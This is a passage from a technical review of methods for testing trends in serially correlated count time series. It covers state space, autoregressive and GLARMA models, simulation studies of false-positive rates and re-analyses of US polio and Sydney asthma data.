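**Monte Carlo EM.** Chan and Ledolter adapted the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm in 1995. Starting from rough parameter values, the computer draws many hidden paths that are plausible given the counts and treats them as data. A Poisson regression with Zₜ as an offset then estimates *a* and *b*, and a regression of Zₜ on Zₜ₋₁ estimates f and σ². The computer uses these estimates to draw new paths, and the cycle repeats. *Graphical estimation of multivariate count time series* (Sathish, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay, 2023) applies this approach to six years of weekly dengue counts from the wards of Greater Mumbai, with a latent process that links the wards. The algorithm converges slowly, and the random draws make it hard to tell when it has finished. Standard errors require further calculation.

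**Importance sampling.** Durbin and Koopman's 1997 method estimates the likelihood itself. The analyst finds a model with normal distributions that resembles the Poisson model near the most likely path, then draws paths from it, which is easy. Each draw gets a weight equal to its probability under the Poisson model divided by its probability under the approximate one. The average weight estimates L, and an optimiser searches for the parameters that make L largest. The estimate becomes unreliable if a few draws account for nearly all the total weight.

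**Laplace approximation and INLA.** A Laplace approximation uses no random draws. It finds the most likely path Z\*, measures how sharply the probability falls away from it, and replaces the integrand by a normal curve with the same peak and curvature:

L ≈ p(Y, Z\*) × (2π)^(n/2) / √|H|

where H is the matrix of curvatures. Wang built an approximate likelihood for the count model that also avoids simulation. Integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA) is a Bayesian extension. As Franco and colleagues describe it, the computer lays out a grid of values for f and σ², applies the approximation at each, and weights the results by how well each pair explains the counts. The output is a probability distribution for the slope. INLA requires the hidden process to be normally distributed on the log scale, which holds here.

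**Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC)** is also Bayesian. It draws a chain of samples of the coefficients, f, σ² and the whole hidden path, in which values appear in proportion to their posterior probability. It works for almost any model, including one with terms for reporting delays or level shifts. But it is slow, and the analyst must check that the chain has covered the whole distribution. This is hardest when f is close to 1, because a lasting rise in Z is then difficult to separate from a higher intercept or a steeper slope.

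All four fit the same model, so they should agree unless an approximation fails. The Bayesian methods, INLA and MCMC, have an advantage for trend testing because they average over the values of s² and f that are consistent with the data, whereas a plug-in correction treats its estimates as exact. This averaging widens the interval for the slope. With only a few years of data, many values of f are plausible, so the prior for f also affects the interval's width. Analysts should report the prior and try others.

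#### Composite likelihood

Composite likelihood replaces the large integral for the probability of the whole series with many small ones. The analyst calculates the probability of each pair of neighbouring months, which takes at most a double integral, and multiplies these probabilities together. Barreto-Souza and Chan mention a two-step version from Sørensen, which first estimates the regression coefficients while ignoring the correlation and then uses composite likelihood for the latent process. Because the pairs overlap, the product counts the same information more than once, so standard errors taken directly from it would be wrong and need a correction like the HAC one.

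### Letting past counts drive the model

Observation-driven models avoid the integral altogether. In Heinen's Poisson autoregression, the expected count λₜ depends on the last count and the last expected count:

λₜ = ω + α·Yₜ₋₁ + β·λₜ₋₁

Given parameter values, the analyst can calculate each λₜ in turn from known data. The likelihood is a product of Poisson probabilities, and fitting takes seconds.

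Testing for serial correlation is also easy. The analyst fits the model with and without α and β and compares twice the difference in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution. Heinen says that testing for correlation is difficult in Zeger's latent process. The p-value is only approximate because the chi-squared result assumes that the data can identify both α and β, but β has no effect on a settled series when α is zero.

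In the simple version, α and β determine both the correlation and the overdispersion. The variance-to-mean ratio is 1 + α²/(1 − (α + β)²). With α + β = 0.7, this ratio can't exceed 1.96, but the main example has the same persistence and a ratio of 4. Heinen uses a double Poisson distribution, which has a separate parameter for dispersion. The R package *tscount*, by Liboschik, Fokianos and Fried, offers a negative binomial version for the same purpose.

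#### What the trend coefficient means

A trend enters most naturally on the log scale. One form available in *tscount* is

log λₜ = ω + α·log(Yₜ₋₁ + 1) + β·log λₜ₋₁ + η·t

The coefficient η looks like the slope *b* of an ordinary Poisson trend, but it isn't. Suppose the log of the expected count grows by *b* each month. The left side then rises by *b*, while the right side rises by about αb + βb + η. Setting them equal gives

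b = η / (1 − α − β)

If α + β = 0.7 and η = 0.005, counts grow by 22% a year, but reading η as the growth rate would give only 6%. The difference is growth that comes through the earlier counts, which are themselves rising. A test of η = 0 is still a test for no trend, but the growth rate and its confidence interval have to be calculated from η/(1 − α − β), so the interval must also account for uncertainty in α and β.

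Generalised linear autoregressive moving average (GLARMA) models keep the coefficient closer to its usual meaning. They write

log μₜ = a + b·t + Zₜ

and build Zₜ from past residuals instead of past counts. With one autoregressive term, Zₜ = f·(Zₜ₋₁ + eₜ₋₁), where e is the residual Yₜ − μₜ divided by a power of μₜ. Residuals average zero whether or not the series is growing, so they don't carry the trend forward. Here *b* is approximately the monthly growth rate. Zₜ resembles the latent process of a state space model, except that the analyst can compute it from the data.

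Little theory supports using these models to test for a trend. Franco and colleagues report that proofs of stable behaviour for GLARMA cover only simple cases without a trend and depend on the power used to scale the residuals. A standard error for η in a Poisson autoregression with explanatory variables depends on the usual normal approximation, which Liboschik and colleagues only conjecture to hold, using simulations as support.

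Integer autoregressions, another observation-driven family, treat part of this month's count as survivors from last month's and the rest as new arrivals. Kong and Lund point out that these models handle changing means poorly. If 70% survive and the expected count falls from 30 to 20, new arrivals would have to average −1, which is impossible.

Franco and colleagues found in simulations that parameter-driven and observation-driven models gave very similar coefficients for the explanatory variables. The estimates of persistence and the forecasts depended much more on which kind of process had produced the data. When persistence was close to the point where the series stops being stationary, the parameter-driven model did much better. This matters for incident counts because they may drift slowly without ever returning to a fixed level.

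### A fixed line or a wandering level

Every method so far assumes that the counts fluctuate around a fixed line and tests the null hypothesis that this line is flat. The effect of a shock may last for months, but it eventually fades and the counts return to the line.

A random-walk level is the alternative:

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + b + uₜ

Lₜ is the log of the expected count, and each shock uₜ changes it permanently. The drift *b* is the average monthly growth. Under the null hypothesis that *b* is zero, Lₜ still wanders and can climb for years by chance. This is a stochastic trend, which corresponds to f = 1 in the state space model.

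Around a fixed line, each month gives a new reading of where the line is, and shocks in different directions cancel out. The standard error of the slope therefore falls quickly as the series gets longer, roughly with n^1.5. With a random walk, old shocks stay in the level and never cancel. Even an analyst who could observe the level perfectly would have only the total change to go on. The best estimate of the drift is

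b̂ = (Lₙ − L₁) / (n − 1)

and its standard error is σ/√(n − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the monthly shocks. Counting weekly instead of monthly would not help, and neither would a larger database.

The table shows the smallest estimated growth that would be significant at the 5% level in a database with about 30 incidents a month. The fixed-line case uses s² = 0.1 and f = 0.7, and the random walk has typical monthly shocks of 10%.

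| Null hypothesis | 5 years of data | 10 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Flat line, independent months | 3% a year | 1% a year |
| Flat line, stationary latent process | 14% a year | 5% a year |
| Random-walk level, no drift | 36% a year | 24% a year |

With shocks of 10% a month, a level with no drift typically rises or falls by a factor of about 2 over five years. A count that has doubled in that time is therefore weak evidence of drift, even though the evidence would look overwhelming in a naive test. More data makes the naive test worse, because the z-statistic for the slope of a fitted straight line tends to grow with the length of the series even when the drift is zero.

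The data rarely show which null hypothesis is right. With f = 0.95, about half of a shock remains after 13 months, which is hard to distinguish from a shock that never fades using only five years of counts. The choice therefore has to depend partly on why the counts change. A surge of press interest in chatbots will probably pass. The effect is more likely to last when millions of people start using a new kind of AI system or when a database gains more editors.

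If the level follows a random walk and has doubled, the expected count is twice as high as before, even if a test finds no significant drift. This result means only that the past rise is weak evidence for a steady force that will keep pushing the count up. An analyst needs less evidence to say that incidents have become more frequent than to extrapolate a growth rate.

Some models with a wandering level are easy to fit. Heinen describes one by Harvey and Fernandes in which the Poisson mean has a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, unrelated to the intercept and slope above. Each month the model multiplies *a* and *b* by a number ω below 1. This leaves the expected level, a/b, unchanged but increases the level's variance, because the level may have moved. The model then adds the new count to *a* and 1 to *b*. The forecast is in effect a weighted average of past counts in which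 each month's weight is ω times the next month's. With ω = 0.9, the forecast effectively uses about ten months of data. The likelihood has a closed form, so the analyst needs neither simulation nor a Laplace approximation.

The table below compares the main options for testing a trend in a monthly series.

| Method | What the analyst fits | What it assumes | Main weakness for a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
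| Plug-in correction | Poisson regression, then s² and f from the residuals | Stationary latent process, usually AR(1) | Residuals understate s² and f in short series |
| HAC errors | Poisson regression, then residual products up to lag ℓ | Correlation fades within a few lags | Misses slow correlation |
| Zeger's equations | Coefficients and latent moments in a loop | Correct mean, variance and correlations | Same bias in s² and f |
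| State space model | All parameters together, by simulation or approximation | A full distribution for the hidden process | Heavy computation, and priors matter in short series |
| Poisson autoregression | One likelihood, with past counts as predictors | Past counts directly affect the expected count | Coefficient η is not the growth rate |
| GLARMA | One likelihood, with past residuals as predictors | Past residuals directly affect the expected count | Little theory for series with a trend |
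| Random-walk level with drift | A state space model with f = 1 | Shocks to the level are permanent | Only very fast growth is detectable in a few years |

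## Simulation studies of false positives

The formulas behind these methods hold for long series, but a monthly database usually has 50 to 150 observations. To see how a test behaves at that length, statisticians simulate thousands of series from a known process, run the test on each, and count the wrong answers. The false-positive rate is the share of significant results when the series contain no trend. For series with a trend, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of 95% confidence intervals that include the true slope. Coverage of 89% corresponds to a false-positive rate of 11%.

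Many studies don't report a false-positive rate, but give the spread of the slope estimates across the simulated series, which is the true standard error, and the average standard error that the method reports. Readers can estimate the false-positive rate from the ratio of the two. If the reported standard error is 10% too small, a nominal 5% test gives false positives about 8% of the time. The rate rises to about 12% if the standard error is 20% too small, and to 33% if it is half the true size. These estimates are slightly too low because reported standard errors vary between series, and the smaller ones add more false positives than the larger ones remove.

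### How badly the naive test fails

Wang simulated 5,000 series modelled on US polio counts, each with 168 months and an average of about 1.3 cases a month. The latent factor had a variance of 0.77 and a correlation of about 0.77 between neighbouring months. The slope estimates from ordinary Poisson regression averaged −4.87 per thousand months, close to the true value of −4.80, but their standard deviation was 4.26, about three times the naive standard error of 1.40.

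The implied false-positive rate for a naive test on trendless series of this kind is 52%, even though the counts are very low. The simulation also supports the hand formula for variance inflation. For these values, the formula gives a true standard error 3.0 times the naive one, and the simulated ratio was 3.04.

### How well corrections work in short series

The matrix formula of Davis and colleagues raises the standard error in the polio design to 4.12, which implies a false-positive rate of 6%. That is close to ideal, but the calculation used the true latent variance and correlation from the simulation, which an analyst of real data would have to estimate.

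Wang tested those estimates in series of 100 observations whose expected count rose from about 3 to 7. In one setting, the latent variance was 1 and the correlation between neighbouring months was 0.87. Zeger's estimator gave an average variance of 0.49, and a bias-corrected version gave 0.71. The estimated correlations also fell too quickly as the gap between months grew. At six months, the average estimate with Zeger's method was 0.17, while the true value was 0.45.

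Summing the average estimated covariances over the first six lags gives a standard error about 38% too small with Zeger's estimator and 21% too small with the adjusted one, which implies false-positive rates of 22% and 12%. To keep the true rate at 5%, an analyst using the adjusted estimator would have to treat a trend as significant only if its reported p-value was below about 0.013.

In the most demanding settings in *Parameter-driven models for time series of count data*, the variance of the counts was five times their mean and neighbouring counts had a correlation of 0.5. The formula's standard errors for a trend were half the true size or less in these settings, which implies false-positive rates of 33% to 35%. The rates were lower for HAC standard errors with a single lag, at 11% when the latent process varied continuously and 26% when it switched between two levels. The paper estimated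 the latent covariances without assuming an autoregressive pattern and reports similar results for series of 100 observations. Both methods were accurate when the explanatory variable was a yes-or-no indicator instead of a trend.

In *A novel correction method for modelling parameter-driven autocorrelated time series*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on short series of counts. They simulated 10,000 series for each setting, with lengths from 20 to 500 and latent correlations from 0.2 to 0.8. Each series had a steady trend, and they tested for a change in level or slope at the midpoint. When the latent correlation was 0.6 or more, the correction of Davis and colleagues slightly underestimated it, and tests using that correction found too many false changes.

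Xu and colleagues proposed a more cautious correction. It estimates the latent correlation at each of the first five lags, converts each significant estimate to its one-month equivalent, and uses the largest. It controlled the false-positive rate once the series reached 340 observations, but that is 28 years of monthly data. This agrees with Brännäs and Johansson (1994), who found in *Time series count data regression* that Poisson regression with a corrected covariance matrix gives reliable inferences for "longer time series".

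Fitting the whole state space model looks more promising. Wang generated 1,000 series of 100 observations with a trend, four seasonal terms and one or two events a month. The log of the latent factor had a correlation of 0.66 between neighbouring months. Durbin and Koopman's importance-sampling method gave an average standard error of 5.77 for the trend, against a true value of 5.62. A related method by Kuk, which reuses one set of simulated paths, gave 4.85 against a true value of 5.83.

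The good result for Durbin and Koopman's method calls for some caution because Wang fitted the same model that had generated the data and started the search at the true parameter values. Even so, the method underestimated persistence, with an average estimate of 0.54 when the true value was 0.66. The dependence was also weaker than in the settings where the simpler corrections failed badly, so the simulation does not show that a full likelihood would have worked in those settings.

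For observation-driven models, Fung and Huang (2015), in *Semiparametric generalized linear models for time-series data*, tested for a trend in 1,000 simulated trendless series of 250 observations. They used a likelihood-ratio test based on a GLARMA model that estimates the distribution of the counts from the data. At the nominal 5% level, the test was significant in 6.6% of series. The standard error with 1,000 series is about 0.7 percentage points, so the excess is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The serial dependence lasted only one period, which is an easy case.

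The table collects the results for trends. All rates except those from Fung and Huang are implied by the standard errors.

| Method | Simulated series | False-positive rate at nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Poisson regression | Wang, 168 months, latent correlation 0.77 | 52% |
| Matrix formula, true latent values | Same series | 6% |
| Matrix formula, Zeger's estimates | Wang, 100 months, latent correlation 0.87 | 22% |
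| Matrix formula, bias-adjusted estimates | Same series | 12% |
| State space model, Durbin and Koopman | Wang, 100 months, log-scale correlation 0.66 | 4% |
| State space model, Kuk | Same series | 10% |
| GLARMA, estimated distribution | Fung and Huang, 250 observations, one-period dependence | 6.6% |

With 50 to 150 months of data, a correction therefore removes most but not all of the excess false positives. The number left is largest when the latent process is persistent, which is also when a correction is most needed.

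### Testing the residuals before correcting

Some analysts test the residuals for serial correlation and correct the standard error only if the test is significant. This can go wrong when the test misses correlation that is present, so Wang simulated correlated series to measure how often six tests detect it. The table gives the share of series in which each test did so, with its threshold set to give false alarms in exactly 5% of series. The latent factor had a variance of 1.

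| Correlation of the log latent factor | 100 months, linear trend | 100 months, seasonal cycle | 1,000 months, linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10–13% | 7–11% | 60–70% |
| 0.4 | 31–39% | 20–33% | almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 66–80% | 47–68% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 93–97% | 91–96% | 100% |

The tests usually detect strong correlation in 100 months of data when the latent swings are this large, but they miss moderate correlation in most series. Moderate correlation still matters because the inflation formula implies that, with a correlation of 0.4 and these counts, a quasi-Poisson test would find a false trend about 15% of the time.

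Without adjusted thresholds, the tests also differ in how often they raise a false alarm. At 100 observations, the Ljung–Box test, a standard check that combines the residual correlations at several lags, rejected independence in 3.5% to 4.7% of series with an independent latent process. A test built on bias-adjusted latent correlations rejected it in up to 13%. Brännäs and Johansson found that conventional tests of this type reject too often. A false alarm does little harm, since the analyst then allows for correlation that isn't there, but missing a real correlation leaves a standard error that is too small.

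Tests for a latent process perform better. Brännäs and Johansson found that overdispersion tests had about the right false-positive rate. Wang tried a new test on 10,000 series of 168 independent Poisson counts with the same fitted means as the polio data. The new test uses squared residuals, as the standard test does. It gave a significant result in only 2.8% of series instead of 5%, so it rejects the null hypothesis too rarely.

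### When the correction assumes the wrong dependence

An analyst never knows the true form of the latent process. *Parameter-driven models for time series of count data* fitted a hidden Markov model with two levels to series whose latent process varied continuously. The reported standard error for the trend was 0.046, but the true one was 0.054, which implies a false-positive rate of about 10%. When the latent process had two levels, the reported and true standard errors were both 0.012.

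A model can also account for serial correlation correctly but fail because it assumes the wrong distribution for the counts. Fung and Huang simulated 1,000 series of 500 negative binomial counts, with a mean of about 1.3, a trend, a seasonal cycle and mild autocorrelation. They fitted three GLARMA models with the correct trend and correlation structure. The 95% interval covered the true trend in 94.3% of the series with the negative binomial model and 93.8% with an estimated distribution, but only 88.9% with a Poisson model. For the autocorrelation coefficient, the Poisson model's coverage was only 66.3%. Adding a lagged term to a Poisson regression is therefore not enough if the counts remain overdispersed.

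Larger comparisons exist for interrupted time series, which test whether a level or trend changes after an event such as a vaccine's introduction. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) and *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) both simulated continuous outcomes, so their results apply only partly to counts.

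Bottomley and colleagues simulated series that deliberately violated the usual assumption that correlation fades gradually, as it does in a first-order autoregressive process. In their series, the correlation always vanished after three lags. They used 20 patterns of correlation and series of 20, 50, 100 and 300 observations, with 2,000 series for each combination. The Prais–Winsten method assumes a first-order autoregressive process, estimates its single correlation, and transforms the data to remove it. Its confidence intervals still generally had coverage closer to 95% than those from either HAC standard errors or more flexible models selected automatically by fit.

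Wrongly assuming an autoregressive process overstates the uncertainty, which probably explains part of this success because it offsets the tendency to underestimate correlation in short series. In the strongest pattern, the correlations at the first three lags were 0.74, 0.48 and 0.23, which multiply the variance by about 3.9 for a slowly changing variable. An autoregressive process with the same first correlation would multiply it by 6.7.

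With incident counts, the same assumption can instead make the standard error too small. A weak but persistent latent factor produces small correlations that fade slowly, as in the earlier example with 5 incidents a month, but Prais–Winsten would model them as disappearing within a month or two.

### What the simulated series leave out

The simulated counts are mostly low, between about 1 and 7 a month, but the results still have some relevance to databases with higher counts because the variance inflation depends on the mean count multiplied by the latent variance. That product is about 1 in Wang's polio design and about 5 in the 100-month series with a latent variance of 1. A database with 30 incidents a month and a latent variance of 0.1 has a product of 3, which is within that range. The match is imperfect because a latent factor with a variance of 1 produces occasional extreme months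 that one with a variance of 0.1 does not.

A more serious limit is that a simulation tests a method only against the kind of dependence its designer put in. In all of these studies, shocks eventually fade and the series returns to its underlying line. The studies of counts also share many design choices. The simulations by Wang, by Xu and colleagues, and in part of the 2017 paper all used a latent factor whose logarithm follows a normal autoregression, so their agreement does not independently confirm that the methods work for other processes.

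None of the designs includes a level that wanders permanently, a jump that the model leaves out, or recent months that are incomplete because reports arrive late. A false-positive rate near 5% in these studies therefore doesn't show that the test would keep that rate for a database whose editors changed their search methods halfway through. To find out, an analyst would have to simulate series with that change, knowing roughly when it happened and how large it was.

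## What happened when disease series were re-analysed

Nobody knows the true trend in real data, so a test's mistakes can't be counted as they can in a simulation. But applying many methods to one series shows which conclusions depend on the method. The usual test case for count models is the series of US polio cases that Zeger used in 1988 to illustrate the latent process model.

### Was US polio declining?

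The data are the monthly numbers of polio cases that the US Centers for Disease Control reported from January 1970 to December 1983. The 168 counts have a mean of 1.33 and a variance of 3.50. Most months had a few cases or none, but one had 14.

The main question is whether incidence was falling. Nearly every analysis fits an intercept, a straight-line trend, a yearly cycle and a half-yearly cycle. Authors give the trend per thousand months, so a coefficient of −4.80 means a fall of 5.6% a year, or about 55% over the whole period.

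Davis and Wu report the ordinary Poisson fit and the correction by Davis and colleagues, and add their own negative binomial and state space fits. Later comparisons by Wang and Heinen include Zeger's estimate. *Parameter-driven models for time series of count data* gives a HAC standard error. The observation-driven fits come from Heinen and from Sutradhar, in *Best Practice Recommendation for Forecasting Counts*.

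| Method | Trend per 1,000 months | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson regression, naive | −4.80 | 1.40 | −3.43 |
| Negative binomial regression, naive | −4.35 | 1.97 | −2.21 |
| Zeger's equations | −4.35 | 2.68 | −1.62 |
| Poisson regression, corrected by Davis and colleagues | −4.80 | 4.12 | −1.17 |
| Negative binomial regression, corrected | −4.35 | 3.31 | −1.32 |
| Poisson regression, HAC | −4.80 | 2.55 | −1.88 |
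| Poisson state space model | −3.60 | 2.75 | −1.31 |
| Negative binomial state space model | −3.47 | 3.38 | −1.03 |
| Heinen, autoregression without the month of 14 cases | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.50 |
| Sutradhar, Poisson autoregression, first 160 months | −5.89 | 1.94 | −3.04 |
| Sutradhar, negative binomial autoregression, first 160 months | −5.02 | 2.83 | −1.77 |

The fit in the first row gives a highly significant decline, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 8.7% a year. After the correction of Davis and colleagues, the interval runs from a decline of 14% a year to growth of 4%, so the decline is no longer significant. The naive negative binomial fit, which allows for overdispersion but not serial correlation, still gives a significant decline, which Davis and Wu call a "false significance".

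A z-statistic of −1.62 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, so the evidence of a decrease was weak at best. Published summaries of this case disagree, and according to the data set's help page on Quantargo, Zeger concluded that there was evidence of a decrease.

#### Why the estimates move less than the standard errors

Correcting the standard error does not change the Poisson estimate of −4.80. The other methods that use all 168 months re-estimate the slope, but they fit the same line to the same counts and change only the weight given to each month. Their estimates range from −3.5 to −4.4, so they differ from the Poisson estimate by at most 1.3, about a third of the corrected standard error.

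The state space estimates are probably shallower because the latent process can absorb some of the high counts in the early 1970s. In an ordinary regression, only the trend and the seasonal terms can account for them.

The standard error, by contrast, depends on how much independent information the 168 months contain, which each method estimates differently. The corrected analysis raises it from the naive value of 1.40 to 4.12, which multiplies the variance by nearly nine. In effect, the corrected analysis treats the series as holding about a ninth of the information about the trend that the naive analysis assumed.

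The evidence for a seasonal pattern weakens much less. The coefficient of the yearly sine term is −0.53, and its standard error rises only from 0.11 to 0.17, so polio was clearly seasonal by either standard error.

#### Why the corrected methods still disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the latent process. Davis and colleagues used Zeger's values, a latent variance of 0.77 and a correlation of 0.77 between neighbouring months. Davis and Wu estimated nearly the same correlation but a variance of only 0.36, because their negative binomial distribution treats some of the scatter as independent noise. That leaves less variation that is correlated from month to month, so the standard error falls from 4.12 to 3.31.

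The assumed shape of the correlation matters even more. The value of 4.12 assumes that the latent process is a first-order autoregression. *Parameter-driven models for time series of count data* applied the same formula without that assumption, estimating the covariance separately at each lag, and obtained 1.79. The paper describes the trend as not significant with either value, but −4.80 divided by 1.79 is −2.68, which is significant at the 1% level.

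The 1.79 is hard to trust, though, because the same calculation gives the yearly cosine term a standard error of 0.009, compared with a naive standard error of 0.097. In Zeger's model a corrected standard error can't be smaller than the naive one. The covariance estimates at individual lags are noisy and can be negative, and here they evidently cancelled too much of the variance. The HAC value of 2.55 avoids this calculation, but HAC standard errors for a trend also tend to be too small.

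Sutradhar's models treat part of each month's count as carried over from the month before, with an estimated correlation of 0.23 in the Poisson version. That correlation falls to about 0.05 after two months and 0.01 after three, so it inflates the variance of an estimated slow trend by a factor of only 1.6. The Poisson version, which leaves out any further overdispersion, shows a significant decline. The negative binomial version has almost the same correlation but shows no significant decline.

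Heinen's coefficient of −1.0 is far from the others in the table largely because it measures only the direct effect of the trend, while his models also pass the decline on through earlier counts. If the trend term multiplies the expected count, as Heinen proposes, the long-run growth rate is roughly the coefficient times (1 − β)/(1 − α − β). For his three simplest models this gives about −2.5 to −4.0 per thousand months, much closer to the other estimates. None of his six models finds a significant trend.

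The same model can give different answers depending on how it is fitted. Nelson and Leroux (2006), in *Statistical models for autocorrelated count data*, fitted a state space model with autoregressive correlation to the polio counts by several methods, including Markov chain Monte Carlo and approximate likelihood. The estimates and standard errors differed substantially, especially for the parameters of the latent process, although the forecasts were similar. A good forecast of next month's cases is therefore weak evidence that the standard error of the trend is correct.

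Residual checks favour one of the more cautious fits, the negative binomial version of Davis and Wu's state space model, which has a z-statistic of only −1.03. A Ljung–Box test on its residuals gave a p-value of 0.15, compared with 0.001 for the Poisson version, whose residuals were still correlated.

#### One month with 14 cases

The highest count, 14, is for November 1972. Heinen suspected a recording error and removed it because it strongly affected some coefficients.

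The month accounts for much of the apparent overdispersion. Without it, the variance of the series falls from 3.50 to about 2.55 and the mean from 1.33 to 1.25, so the excess of variance over the mean shrinks by 40%. The month also steepens the decline because it comes early in the series. A first-order calculation from the published coefficients suggests that dropping it would change the Poisson trend from −4.8 to about −3.9. The decline would still be significant in the naive test, so this one month does not explain the false certainty.

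The month should be dropped if its count is a typing error, but a real outbreak is part of the incidence that the analyst wants to measure. In the autumn of 1972, polio broke out at a boarding school in Greenwich, Connecticut, where many pupils were unvaccinated, so a real cluster seems more likely than an error. An analyst can report the trend with and without the month, or add a term for the month to the model. The software of Liboschik and colleagues supports the second approach, which is called intervention analysis.

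Sutradhar also tried to fit the Harvey–Fernandes model, in which the level changes randomly over time, but the equations did not converge. He blamed four large counts, of 9, 14, 7 and 8, and replaced each with 1, the rounded mean of the other months. The model then converged with a trend of −3.62. The large counts may not have been the only obstacle, because the intercept he included cancels out of the model's likelihood, so the data can't determine it. Two of the large counts are early and steepen the decline, while the other two are from 1979 and flatten it, so their effects on the trend partly offset each other.

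### Asthma at a Sydney hospital

By contrast, Wang found no upward or downward trend in daily asthma presentations at Campbelltown Hospital, near Sydney, and instead examined whether they depended on the day of the week, the weather and air pollution. The series has 1,461 counts, one for each day from 1990 to 1993.

In a search through temperature, humidity, ozone and nitrogen oxides, only humidity seemed to be associated with asthma. The final model used average humidity, with its seasonal cycle removed, over the week about 12 to 18 days before the presentations. It also included a set of seasonal cycles and separate terms for Sundays and Mondays.

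| Variable | Coefficient | z, naive | z, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0.230 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Monday | 0.236 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Humidity | 0.210 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

All three effects remain significant, and only the evidence for humidity, which changes more slowly, weakens much. Presentations were about 26% higher on Sundays and 27% higher on Mondays than on other days. The model has no trend, the term that serial correlation affects most. The latent process is also much weaker than in the polio data. Its estimated variance is 0.054, so it typically moves the expected count by about 23%, compared with 88% for polio.

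Neither the correction nor the z-statistic of 3.2 accounts for the search that produced the humidity variable. An analyst who tries several weather and pollution measures at many delays will sometimes find a strong association by chance, even if the standard errors are correct.

Only the conclusion about whether the days were correlated depended on the method. A Ljung–Box test on the first five lags of the residuals gave a p-value of 0.056, which many analysts would accept as consistent with independence. With ten lags, the p-value was 0.004. A test based on the estimated correlations of the latent process gave a p-value of about 2 in 100 million with five lags. That test raises false alarms too often in short series, but not nearly often enough to explain such a small value.

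### Contagion as a cause of serial correlation

Polio passes from person to person, so one month's cases can cause some of the next month's and make the counts correlated. For example, the counts of 7 and 8 for May and June 1979 coincide with an outbreak among unvaccinated Amish communities. Those 15 cases were not independent evidence about the national level of polio.

Suppose each reported case leads on average to 0.7 further cases, those lead to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 more, and so on. One new introduction of the disease then produces an average of 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 cases, including the first. The cases are therefore not independent of each other, even if the introductions are.

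Contagion can also lower later counts. A large measles epidemic leaves many people immune, so the next season may have unusually few cases. The correlation between counts is then positive at lags of a few weeks and negative at longer lags, a pattern that a first-order autoregression with a positive coefficient can't reproduce.

But counts can be serially correlated without contagion. Asthma doesn't spread between patients, yet its daily counts are correlated, presumably because pollen, weather and respiratory infections affect many people over the same few days. A latent process suits shared conditions like these and an observation-driven model suits contagion, but many diseases have both sources of dependence. Heinen points out that a single large count of a rare disease may mean that the disease is spreading or may be an isolated event.

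### How surveillance models separate background from outbreaks

Health agencies monitor disease counts mainly to notice outbreaks early. To do this, they need to estimate what the count would have been without an outbreak, which depends on the season and the long-term level. In 1963 Robert Serfling fitted a trend and a yearly cycle to US deaths from pneumonia and influenza outside epidemic periods. Deaths well above the fitted curve signalled an epidemic.

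The seasonal terms are usually pairs of sine and cosine waves. A yearly pair describes a smooth cycle of any height and timing, and adding a half-yearly pair allows a second peak or a sharper one. In the Poisson fit to the polio data, the two pairs make the expected count about five times as high in November as in March. Without these terms, the seasonal cycle would remain in the residuals and look like serial correlation.

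#### A background that can drift

Serfling's method needs someone to decide which periods were epidemics. A state space model can estimate this from the counts by splitting the log of the expected count into parts:

log μₜ = Lₜ + Sₜ + Oₜ

Lₜ is a background level that drifts slowly, Sₜ is the seasonal pattern, and Oₜ is an outbreak effect that is usually zero. Each week the model forecasts the next count from the background level and the seasonal pattern. If the count is far above the forecast, the model raises the probability that an outbreak has begun.

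The forecast must allow for uncertainty about the background as well as Poisson noise. With an expected count of 20, Poisson noise alone has a standard deviation of 4.5, and the upper end of a 95% range is about 29. If the background is also uncertain by 15%, the standard deviation rises to 5.4 and the upper end to about 31. A threshold that ignores this uncertainty would trigger more false alarms.

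The model distinguishes an outbreak from the background by how quickly each changes. If the model allows the background to change by 20% a week, the estimated background will rise with an outbreak and hide it. But a model that allows almost no change will classify gradual growth as a long outbreak. The counts contain some information about how fast the background changes, but in a short series the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumption.

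In 1999, Le Strat and Carrat proposed modelling surveillance data with a hidden Markov model, which separates epidemic from non-epidemic periods more sharply by switching between two states. The model gives each week a probability of belonging to the epidemic state. Sutradhar chose which large counts to replace, but an analyst using this model doesn't have to.

Separating outbreaks from the background also changes what the trend measures. If outbreaks become rarer while the background stays level, the total number of cases falls but the background trend is flat. An analyst who wants to know whether the burden of disease is falling needs the trend in the total.

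#### The endemic–epidemic model

Held, Höhle and Hofmann proposed a model in 2005 that includes contagion directly. It splits the expected count itself, instead of its logarithm:

μₜ = νₜ + λYₜ₋₁

log νₜ = a + b·t + seasonal terms

The endemic part, νₜ, covers cases that the previous period's count doesn't explain, such as infections from abroad. The epidemic part, λYₜ₋₁, is proportional to the previous count. The model usually assumes that counts follow a negative binomial distribution with mean μₜ, which allows for further overdispersion. For data from several regions, another term adds recent cases in neighbouring regions to represent spread between them.

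If νₜ stays at ν and λ is below 1, the average count settles at ν/(1 − λ). With ν = 6 and λ = 0.7, the average is 20 cases per period, of which 6 are endemic and 14 follow from earlier cases.

The model also gives a simple formula for the damage that contagion does to a naive trend test. If the counts are Poisson given the previous count and the trend is slow, then

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − λ)²

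With λ = 0.7 the factor is 11, so the true standard error is 3.3 times the naive one. This ratio equals the average number of cases per introduction. In a long series without a trend, a naive test would falsely detect a trend 56% of the time. A quasi-Poisson test would still do so 41% of the time, because the variance of the counts is only about twice their mean.

Fitting the full model accounts for this dependence, but the trend coefficient *b* has to be interpreted carefully. If λ is constant, *b* is also the long-run growth rate of the total count, because the total is always the same multiple of ν. If vaccination instead reduces λ from 0.7 to 0.6 while ν stays at 6, the average count falls from 20 to 15 even though the endemic part has no trend. A model that holds λ constant would wrongly attribute this drop to the endemic part. Later versions of the model let λ change over time.

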